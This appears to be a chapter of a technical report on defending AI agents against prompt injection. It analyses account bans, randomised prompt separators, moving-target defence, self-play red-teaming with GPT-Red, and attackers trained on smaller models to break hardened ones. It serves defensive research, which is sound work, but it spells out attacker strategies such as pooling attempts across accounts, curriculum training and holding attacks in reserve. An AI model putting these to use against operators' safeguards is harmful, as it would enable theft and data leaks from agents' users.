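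In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Each level has a different defence. Over about five weeks in late 2024, they collected 279,675 attacks from 15,448 players, about 18 each. The hardest level combined a check for certain words, a second model that judged each exchange, and strict instructions. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached it got the password, depending on the chatbot's task.

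They argue that a defence should be scored on its effect on ordinary users as well as on attackers. Security is the share of attackers who never succeed, and usability is the share of ordinary sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The overall score is

(1 − λ) × security + λ × usability,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the operator gives to usability.

Suppose one defence stops 90% of attackers but interferes with 20% of ordinary sessions, while another stops 70% and interferes with 2%. If security and usability count equally, the defences score 85% and 84%. If usability counts for 80% of the score, the milder defence scores 92% and the stricter one 82%. The score leaves out subtler harm, such as the shorter answers the chatbot gave under strict instructions.

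Pfister and colleagues then calculated how many attacks the game would have stopped if it had ended a player's session after a set number of flagged messages. They counted only attacks that had got past all three defences in the combination. A limit of three flags would have stopped 75% of these, because the players had already sent at least three messages that the combined defence would have flagged. A filter that misses the successful message can therefore still stop the attack if it flags enough of the earlier failed attempts.

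The 75% figure holds only if a player whose session ends can't start another. The limit also blocked more sessions from ordinary users, but the researchers had to simulate these sessions. They built them from 60 legitimate requests written to look suspicious and made them as long as the attackers' sessions, which probably exaggerates the harm to typical users.

A simple calculation shows why it helps to wait for several flags. Suppose a filter flags 1% of an honest customer's messages and half of an attacker's, each independently.

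| Ban after | Chance of banning an honest customer within 100 messages | Average messages before an attacker's ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 63% | 2 |
| 3 flags | 8% | 6 |
| 5 flags | 0.3% | 10 |

Banning an account after three flags instead of one gives the attacker four more messages on average but spares most honest customers. In a deployment that runs for months, however, an honest customer who sends 1,000 messages will get about ten false flags. The operator therefore has to let old flags expire, and a patient attacker can wait for them to expire too.

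Much larger searches leave more evidence. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, found that developing an attack on AI companies' safeguard classifiers triggered many flags, so monitoring has to span many interactions.

### The price of a new account

What a ban achieves depends largely on how hard it is to come back. Suppose an attack takes 300 queries at $0.05 each, the operator bans an account after every 20 queries, and a new account costs $2. The attacker pays $15 for queries and $30 for 15 accounts, or $45 in total. In general, *N* queries at price *q*, with accounts that cost *a* and last *b* queries, cost

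*N* × (*q* + *a*/*b*).

Without bans, the attacker would need only one account and pay $17. Bans raise the cost to $45, which is still too little to deter someone who hopes to steal $1,000. The next table varies the two things an operator can influence. The $50 price for using someone else's verified identity is invented.

| Queries before a ban | Cost of a new account | Accounts needed | Total cost |
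|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2 | 15 | $45 |
| 5 | $2 | 60 | $135 |
| 20 | $50 | 15 | $765 |
| 5 | $50 | 60 | $3,015 |

Faster detection and more expensive accounts reinforce each other, because the cost of accounts depends on *a* divided by *b*. This cost falls mostly on users whose accounts the operator bans, whereas every player had to pay Freysa's rising fee.

Requiring verified identity has a larger effect on attackers who can use only their own identity. They get 20 queries, however much they are willing to pay. If each query has a 1% chance of success, their chance of succeeding at least once is 18% with 20 queries, compared with 95% with 300. A criminal group could still use stolen identities or pay people to lend theirs. The resellers that Anthropic accused of helping to copy Claude replaced banned accounts on a large scale.

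Identity verification also makes wrongful bans more serious. A customer who wrongly loses a $2 account can open another unless the operator has blocked their identity. If an operator wrongly bans one in 1,000 of its million customers, it locks out 1,000 people, so it needs a way for them to appeal.

After a ban, the attacker still has what they learned from the account, and if the agent stays the same, they can continue from a new one. The timing of the ban can also help them work out what triggered it. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest delaying bans, for instance until the account reaches one of a fixed series of query counts, each 10% higher than the last. This hides the exact trigger but lets the attacker make up to 10% more queries.

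### Attempts that account limits miss

An attacker who plants an injection in a web page doesn't need an account with the agent's operator. The agent reads the page while working for an ordinary customer, so any flag or ban would fall on that customer's account. If 10,000 customers' agents each read the page just once and the injection works 0.1% of the time, it will succeed about ten times.

The operator could count flags by website or email sender instead. This would work against a site that the attacker owns, but injections can also appear in product reviews or comments on sites that customers need. The operator could also use a shared store like Blacklight's to look for similar text in pages that different customers' agents read. But newsletters, invoices and standard contracts also repeat the same text, so they could cause as many false alarms as the camera stills did.

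Account limits also miss attackers who pool their attempts. If 100 people send three messages each and share the results, they make 300 attempts without anyone reaching a limit of 20. Most of the people who attacked Freysa and Fiu would have stayed under that limit. A detector that compares messages across accounts could catch a group that sends variations of one text, but it would probably miss people who each try a different idea.

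Limits on the live agent also don't apply to attempts an attacker makes on a copy. Chen and colleagues point out that their detector can't detect attacks developed elsewhere, so they combined it with a classifier trained to resist such attacks. In one test, the training cut the classifier's error rate on attack images developed on another model from 73.8% to 14.4%, but nearly doubled its error rate on ordinary images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

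## Randomising the prompt: the polymorphic prompt defence

An operator can make attacks developed on a copy of an agent less reliable by randomly changing the live agent's prompt, so that it rarely matches the one the attacker practised on. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this for every request, a defence they named Polymorphic Prompt Assembling.

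### New separators for every request

Many agents place a user's text between two markers, called separators, and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the separators are always curly brackets, an attacker can type a closing bracket followed by new instructions, which the model may treat as the operator's. Under the polymorphic defence, software picks a pair of separators at random from a list for each request and puts the user's text between them. It inserts the same pair into the operator's instructions to show where the user's text begins and ends. The software can also choose among several wordings of the instructions.

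Wang and colleagues started with 100 separators, ranging from single brackets to rows of symbols and emoji. They tested these against variants of their 20 strongest attacks and kept 20 separators that failed less than 20% of the time. They then used a genetic algorithm, in which a language model repeatedly wrote variations on the best separators and the researchers tested them. They ended up with 84 separators that each failed at most 10% of the time, and 5% or less on average. Long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best.

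Suppose the list has *n* separators, and the attacker knows all of them but not which one the agent will use next. If a correct guess always succeeds and a wrong guess still succeeds with probability *P*, the attacker's chance of success per attempt is

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *P*.

With 100 separators and *P* at 5%, each attempt has a 5.95% chance of success. If attempts are independent, half of all attackers would succeed by their 12th attempt. A longer list of separators reduces only the chance of a correct guess, so the overall chance of success can never fall below *P*. An attacker may also be able to put several guesses in one message. A message containing 20 of the 84 separators would include the right one 24% of the time, although a filter could easily spot it.

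### What the tests covered

Wang and colleagues collected 1,200 attack texts of 12 kinds and sent each one five times to a text-summarising agent. The table shows the success rate per attempt for all attacks combined and for two of the kinds.

| Model | All attacks | Role playing | Random-looking suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 2.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3% | 10.0% | 0% |
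| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | 33.4% | 0% |

The paper says the defence stops over 98% of attacks across models, but this is true only for the two GPT models. The attacks also did not adapt to the defence. They were texts from earlier research or variants of those texts, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

It is also unclear how much the randomness contributed, because the main test did not include an agent that always used one good separator. The agent changed only the separators and kept the wording of the instructions the same.

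Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the fixed list of separators with ones that contain a new random code for each request. They tested both versions on Llama 3.3 70B. One of the attacks, published after the original defence, disguises words by swapping letters for digits and adds a sense of urgency. It succeeded 88% of the time against the fixed list and 38% against the new separators. At 38% per attempt, an attacker has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

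The drop from 88% to 38% probably came from how the new separators looked, since the attack was a fixed text with no guesses at either kind of separator. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Liu had also worked on the original defence. Neither paper tested an attacker who revises the text after each failure, and no other published test of this defence appears to have done so. The closest evidence is that Nasr and colleagues and Deep and colleagues both broke defences whose markers stay the same. Nasr and colleagues' attacks presented the harmful action as part of the user's task, so changing the markers might not have stopped them.

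### Optimising for the average

Researchers had already tried randomness as a defence for image classifiers. One design resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position inside a border, with about 12,500 possible combinations. When its designers tested attacks tuned to a small set of fixed combinations, the classifier still got 32.8% of the images right. They dismissed an attack on a wider range as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used such an attack to reduce the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten out of ten tries.

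Their method, expectation over transformation, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), a study of objects that fool a classifier from many angles. The attacker looks for an image *x* that maximises the average of *f*(*t*(*x*)), where *t* is a random transformation and *f* measures how close the classifier comes to the wrong answer. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, works out which change would help under each one, and makes the change that helps most on average. Against another randomised defence, ten draws per step were enough. The attacker has to know how the defence makes its random choices, but doesn't need to predict the next one or try all 12,500.

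An attacker can test each text against many random prompts and keep the text with the highest average success rate. Suppose there are 84 pairs of separators. One text always escapes from one particular pair but fails against the rest, while another has a 10% chance against any pair. The first text would be better against an agent that always used that particular pair. But if the agent picks a pair at random each time, the first text works only 1.2% of the time, so the attacker would choose the second.

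In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to injections against a small Llama 2 model. Five defences, including paraphrasing and putting quotation marks around outside text, cut the attack's success by 32%. When the researchers accounted for the defences while optimising the text, success recovered to 85% of its original level. This required the model's weights, and they acknowledge that a filter for unnatural text can catch their attacks.

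Randomness works best against attacks that depend on exact characters. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that changing a few characters often cuts the success rate of machine-optimised suffixes by more than a factor of ten.

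A persuasive request can still work with a few spelling mistakes in it. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of a meaning-based attack 29-fold on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on GPT-4 and on Vicuna, an open model. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), an adaptive version of the same attack succeeded against SmoothLLM between 8% and 60% of the time, depending on the test. The polymorphic defence shows a similar pattern on Llama, where role playing worked a third of the time and random-looking suffixes never did.

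Random prompts slow down an attacker's search for a text that works. If the prompt is fixed and the model always gives the same answer, one try shows whether a text works. But if one text works on 10% of random prompts and another on 20%, an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded needs about 200 tries of each to tell them apart reliably. An attacker with a private copy can make those tries without anyone noticing.

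### Why failures need a penalty

An attack that works against a fixed prompt will usually work again when replayed. If the prompt is drawn at random for each try, the attack may work on only a share *q* of prompts, but the attacker can keep sending it if nobody acts on the failures. With *q* at 10%, the attack has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 99.5% chance in 50.

Now suppose the operator catches each failure with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. As with attacks rehearsed on an imperfect copy, the chance of success before being caught is

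*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

| Share of prompts on which the attack works | No failures caught | 2% caught | 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 100% | 85% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% | 34% | 5% |

Randomising the prompt protects the agent by making a proven attack fail more often, which gives the operator more chances to catch the attacker.

This helps most against repeated theft. With *q* at 10% and *d* at 20%, the attacker has a 36% chance of one theft before being caught, but only a 0.6% chance of five. Against a fixed prompt, someone with a dependable attack might manage all five without failing. The calculation assumes the attacker can't return from another account. It also doesn't apply to an injection on a web page, where the attacker may lose nothing if it fails.

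### Rotating instructions and moving infrastructure

An operator could also change an agent's instructions on a schedule, for instance every day. Security researchers call this general approach moving-target defence. With scheduled changes, an attacker may be able to work out which version is running before attacking it. Randomising every request avoids this weakness.

In *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026) measured how well an attacker could tell apart the configurations of two cloud services. The first service rotated among four versions of Python. One version took about 0.38 milliseconds longer to reply than the others, so an attacker could recognise it by timing replies. Adding random delays would not hide the difference for long, because averaging 100 measurements cuts the noise to a tenth. The second service had 27 configurations, but at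 most nine of them looked alike to an attacker, and only three to an attacker who measured more precisely.

Suppose an agent has five sets of instructions, and an attack works 90% of the time on one of them and never on the rest. If the agent picks a set at random for each request, the attack works 18% of the time. If 20% of failed attempts are caught, an attacker who keeps trying has a 52% chance of succeeding before being caught. But if the agent keeps each set for a day, the attacker can send harmless messages and recognise the weak set from the style of the replies. Attacking only when that set is in use raises the chance to 98%.

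A defence can also change in response to attacks. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a system that rewrites incoming requests and keeps updating how it rewrites them, to try to stop slightly altered versions of requests that the model has refused.

Moving the infrastructure helps only if the attack depends on what moves. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) changed the paths that data took through a small test network. They report that intrusions succeeded 4% to 20% of the time when the paths changed every ten seconds, and 54% to 73% when they changed every 30. These rates match a formula in the paper, so they are probably calculated rather than counted. The formula is the exposed share from the rotation model, squared if the intruder has to find a path twice. With ten-second changes, an intruder who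 needs eight seconds to find a path has a 20% chance each time, and so a 4% chance of finding it twice. The ten-second schedule also raised the processor use of the software controlling the network from 7.6% to 14.9%. Changing paths would not stop an injected email, which has the same effect whichever path it takes to the agent.

*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes regularly destroying the software containers that run AI services and starting new ones from the original image. This removes anything an intruder has left in the old container's working memory. But the new container normally runs the same model with the same instructions, so an injection that worked before can work again. Permanent storage, which may include an agent's long-term memory, also survives by default. Sheriff and colleagues warn that very frequent restarts can hide an attack, because each one removes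 the intruder before anyone notices, and the intruder then breaks in again.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that resets limit how long a compromise lasts but do not prevent it. Resets would still be useful, since 12 of the 21 incidents they reviewed from 2025 and 2026 involved some way of persisting. They rate the disruption to users as high because the agent repeatedly loses its place in its task.

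### When a changing secret helps

A new separator stops only attacks that have to reproduce it. Dorzhiev and Liu use random codes that are far too long to guess, which removes the 1/*n* term from the formula but leaves *P*.

Frequent changes also add little protection against guessing, and making the secret longer helps far more. If an agent always uses the same one of 84 separators, an attacker who crosses off wrong guesses needs 42.5 guesses on average. If the agent picks a new separator for every request, the average rises only to 84.

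Changing the separator for each request limits the damage from a leak, which matters because the model revealed its separators in every run where an attacker asked it to repeat them. A leaked random code is useless for the next request, but a separator from the fixed list will eventually be used again.

A secret protects an agent more reliably if ordinary software checks it and the model never sees it. For example, if every payment requires a one-time code from the user's phone, an attacker can't use injected text to get the code from the agent, because the agent doesn't have it. The attacker might still trick the user into entering the code.

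### The costs of randomising

Randomising the prompt can make an agent less secure if some versions are weaker than others. Wang and colleagues compared five wordings of the instructions on GPT-3.5 and found attack success rates from 21% to 95%. An agent that chose among all five with equal probability would have averaged 47%, more than twice the rate for the best wording alone. In ten tries, an attacker would have an 89% chance of meeting the worst wording at least once. A random mix helps only if each wording is used with the right probability, and a wording that does worse than another against every attack should never be used.

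Randomising the prompt also makes testing harder. By the rule of three, a tester needs 300 failed attacks in a row to show that the success rate is probably below 1%. The 84 separators and five wordings give 420 combinations, so testing each one to that standard would take 126,000 runs. Testing a random sample takes fewer runs but can miss a single weak combination, and an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a 91% chance of encountering that combination at least once.

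The defence takes only 0.06 milliseconds per request. Dorzhiev and Liu found no loss of quality on 100 ordinary requests. A model acting as judge gave the answers an average score of 5.00 out of 5 with the new separators and 4.96 with no defence. Small differences can't be seen in scores so close to the maximum, and varying the instructions would probably change an agent's behaviour more than varying the separators does. Two customers with the same question might then get different answers, and staff investigating a complaint would need a record of the exact prompt.

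## Retraining between releases: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

An agent that gets a new prompt for every request still runs on the same model, so an attack that exploits the model can keep working however the prompt changes. Retraining changes the model itself, which makes it the most thorough form of rotation. It also lets the developer search for attacks as an attacker would, and train the model to resist them, before releasing it.

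OpenAI did this on a large scale for GPT-5.6, the family of models it released in July 2026. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the model that also beat the office vending machine.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve by practising against each other. Each round starts with a task, such as searching a company's files, and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red may change only something an outsider could plausibly control, usually one tool result. It writes an attack, tries it on a defender, sees what happened and revises. Often it also sees how likely the defender was to write each word, which is more feedback than most real attackers get. It then submits a final version, which is the only one that counts.

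Software checks that the attack follows the rules, inserts it into the defender's task and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red is rewarded if the harmful action happens. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

In a smaller trial, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and then dipped as the defender learned to resist each new strategy. Defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against attackers that never learned.

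With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, presumably because a reward based only on success gives little incentive to find new attacks while the old ones still work. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, including its most robust models up to GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, and training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI tested it on a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human attackers did so in 13%. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red's lead over the humans therefore came partly from querying the target to search for attacks and partly from its training.

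### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, just as it had used attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors to train earlier models. It then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways.

One test replayed tool-use attacks that people had written for the Gray Swan competition. All of them failed, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This result is not conclusive. In Anthropic's July tests, stored competition attacks still broke GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, within 15 attempts 20% of the time. The two companies used different selections of attacks, and Anthropic's figure allows for repeated tries.

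Other tests used attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole datasets and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks in the easiest of these tests and just over 50% in the hardest, though some of the tests contained only attacks chosen for their strength.

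Finally, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 live in the competition scenarios, with feedback and without the system-level protections that normally surround the model. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, a rate that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figure for Sol as 3.77%. At that rate, if every scenario were equally hard, an attacker would have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 98% chance in 100. The true figures are probably lower because scenarios differ in difficulty.

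Direct injections did far worse, succeeding 0.05% of the time against Sol. One technique, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

These are large improvements, but the live test favoured GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models. After release, an attacker can train against GPT-5.6 itself.

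### An attacker trained after the release

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write injections, using only whether each attempt had worked as feedback.

At first the attacker learned nothing, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce and two existing training methods never produced one against GPT-5.6. If an untrained attacker succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts, there is an 85% chance that it will have had no success to learn from after 16,000 attempts. A very robust model therefore blocks this kind of search as well as individual attacks.

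Yin and colleagues got around this by training the attacker on easier targets first. They started with GPT-5-nano, an older and smaller model, then moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the new family, and finally to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle one. The table compares the attacker's success with GPT-Red's.

| Attacker and measure | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.32% | 2.94% |
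| Yin and colleagues' attacker, per attempt | 18.3% | 69.6% |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker, within ten attempts | 45.0% | 93.8% |

The tests differ in more than the attacker. OpenAI set its models to reason for longer, used different scenarios, and counted GPT-Red's exploratory queries as attempts. Yin and colleagues also trained their attacker on one of the benchmark's three groups of tasks. On shopping tasks, which it had not trained on, the attacker still succeeded against Terra 31.7% of the time within ten attempts.

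Which model looks safer also depends on the attacker. Luna did slightly better than Terra against GPT-Red and far worse against the new attacker. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found a similar reversal between two versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, that were trained in different ways. On one set of stored injections, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first version and 29.6% against the second. When they trained a new attacker against each version, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first and 37.0% against the second.

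The attacker's success depended heavily on the order of its practice targets. When Yin and colleagues started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attacker's success rate against Luna within ten attempts fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. When they skipped Luna, the success rate against Terra fell from 45.0% to 1.6%. A developer that sells older and smaller models alongside its newest one may therefore be supplying the practice targets an attacker needs.

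This kind of training is also easy to notice. He et al. ran the same underlying method for 250 steps with batches of 64. At those settings, one stage would take about 16,000 attempts, far more than the searches by Nasr et al. used. The model's developer could look for such traffic, although the attacker could spread it over many accounts.

### When more successful attacks teach less

In PIPETTE, He and colleagues tested whether the red-teamer that finds the most attacks also provides the best training. They ran two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open models on 560 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded on 68.75% of the pairings and RL-Hammer's on 33.39%.

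They then trained separate copies of the agent on the attacks each method had found. Some copies were trained by reinforcement learning, and others by imitating the agent's behaviour when no injection was present. The researchers tested every copy on 40 new cases with three unfamiliar attacks, two of which could make about 250 adaptive attempts per case. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, and includes results for PIPETTE's own red-teamer.

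| Agent and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's | On PIPETTE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In the first row, the more successful red-teamer produced a much weaker defender, with 19 broken cases against 11, though the gap could still be partly chance. In the other rows, RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two cases, once in PISmith's favour. The results are good evidence that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training, but weak evidence that it makes training worse.

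He and colleagues think PISmith kept applying the same few strategies to more tasks. Both older methods reward variety but measure it by wording, so an attacker can earn that reward by rephrasing a single trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. An agent trained on thousands of versions of that trick may learn to resist little else.

PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and an algorithm condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. For each later attack, another model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the list explains it, and the software converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

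success × (1 − score),

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A rephrased old trick that the list fully explains earns nothing extra, while a successful attack with a rating of 2 earns 0.75. The software regularly adds new strategies to the list and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't profit by returning to them.

On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's red-teamer broke 70.54% of pairings, slightly more than PISmith, and its attacks produced the most robust defender in every row of the table. So finding many attacks does no harm if they are varied enough. Variety may not explain the whole improvement, though, because the attack collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled from them, and nobody checked the model's strategy ratings against human judgement.

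The training method affects how useful the agent remains. Imitation made agents robust, but on PIPETTE's attacks it cut Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40.2% to 29.9%. PIPETTE's full method teaches the agent to check whether a tool result contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also compares how likely the agent would be to produce each word of its response if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it, then rewards words that fit ignoring it. With this training, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

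Attacks succeeded against agents trained with the full method in 0% to 10% of the 40 cases, with about 250 adaptive attempts per case. The highest rate was for GPT-OSS-20B, down from 92.5% under the same search before training. These rates are per scenario rather than per attempt, but a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and a more skilful attacker might do better.

He and colleagues trained each agent only once. They suggest that a second round might fail because a new red-teamer would find too few successes to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* offers developers a solution, which is to have the red-teamer practise on the original agent before moving to the hardened one. Attackers can use the same method.

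### How much a new model invalidates

Attacks on an old model lose some of their value when a new one replaces it. How much they lose depends on what the attacker has kept, and exact texts lose the most. In one OpenAI test of known injections against agents that search or call functions, GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of attacks, GPT-5.2 56.8%, GPT-5.4 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%. It took several releases to make most of these attacks useless, even though OpenAI was training its models against injections throughout.

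Attack texts that work in many situations may survive a change of model better than specialised ones. Hofer and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to develop some strings of characters for a single task and others for many tasks. The single-task strings worked 61.3% of the time on that model and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, so they kept about 40% of their effect. The success rate of the many-task strings fell from 47.5% to 36.0%, so they kept about three-quarters. The two models differ in size rather than release date, but an attacker preparing for an upgrade would have the same reason to prefer general attacks.

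Small changes to a model may do very little to stop attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their competition attacks on Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, 35% worked with its reasoning switched off and 30% with it on.

An attacker can also adapt an old attack instead of replaying it. *REPRO* (2026), a study of automated jailbreaking, reports that attacks on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but gives no measured rate.

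When the target model changes, a trained attacker can write new texts for the new model as well as reuse its old ones. Yin and colleagues ran their attacker against GPT-6 Luna without further training, and it succeeded in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts, about half its rate on GPT-5.6 Luna. Further training can restore the success rate lost when the model changes. Against Muse Spark 1.2, a model from another developer, the attacker's success rate rose from 35.5% to 82.3% after it trained on that model.

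### Running different models side by side

An operator could use several models at once instead of waiting for a new one. But choosing one at random for each request has the same drawback as mixing strong and weak prompts, since attacks that the stronger model would resist may work on the weaker one.

Requiring two models to agree before an agent acts is more promising. If an attack had a 10% chance of fooling each model and the chances were independent, it would fool both 1% of the time. But attacks that fool one model often fool the other. Judging by replays of Gray Swan's competition attacks, a second model would have stopped only 19% to 56% of those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the model.

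The benefit of using models from different families depends on which attacks an operator expects. In *It's a TRAP!*, injections that had worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on other models in 39.1% of cases on average, less than half the rate for those that had worked on GPT-5. Using different families is likely to help most against odd strings of characters, which rarely work outside the family they came from. An attacker who can query both models can also look for texts that work on both. The operator also has to pay for two models and handle legitimate actions on which they disagree.

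### Patching faster than the next release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, 11 weeks before the card for GPT-5.6. If an attacker needs one day to find a working attack on each new release, the rotation model from the security games gives an exposed share of 99% for that interval. Products that act through tools may also change less often than the chatbot. On 6 August, ChatGPT received new versions of Sol and Luna, but Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update.

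A filter is quicker to change than a model. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tests a system that updates a filter to block new jailbreaks. Once an attack is detected, a language model writes many similar ones to train the filter. With just one example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the success rate of attacks like those examples more than 240-fold, and that of less familiar variants more than 15-fold. Injections may be harder to filter than jailbreaks because they can look like ordinary business documents.

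OpenAI now combines retraining with continuous testing and repairs. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published in December 2025, describes using automated attackers to find and patch weaknesses in OpenAI's browser agent. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks that work on many requests, and committed to running automated attacks throughout deployment. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a countermeasure and tests again. It can also quickly change the rules on when an agent must ask its user for confirmation, because those rules are in the system message rather than in the model's weights.

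The value of a fast patch depends on how soon somebody notices the attack. Suppose an attacker sends an injection to 100 agents a day and it works on 10% of them, causing ten thefts a day.

| Time to notice | Time to fix | Thefts before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 11 weeks, with the next model | 800 |
| 3 days | 1 day, with a filter | 40 |
| 30 days | 1 day, with a filter | 310 |

An attack that hides its effects from the user, as Gray Swan's competition required, can therefore do a lot of damage even when the developer patches quickly. Rapid response also gives the attacker a reason to keep some attacks in reserve. Someone with five unrelated attacks can use one until a filter blocks it and then switch to the next, while searching for a sixth.
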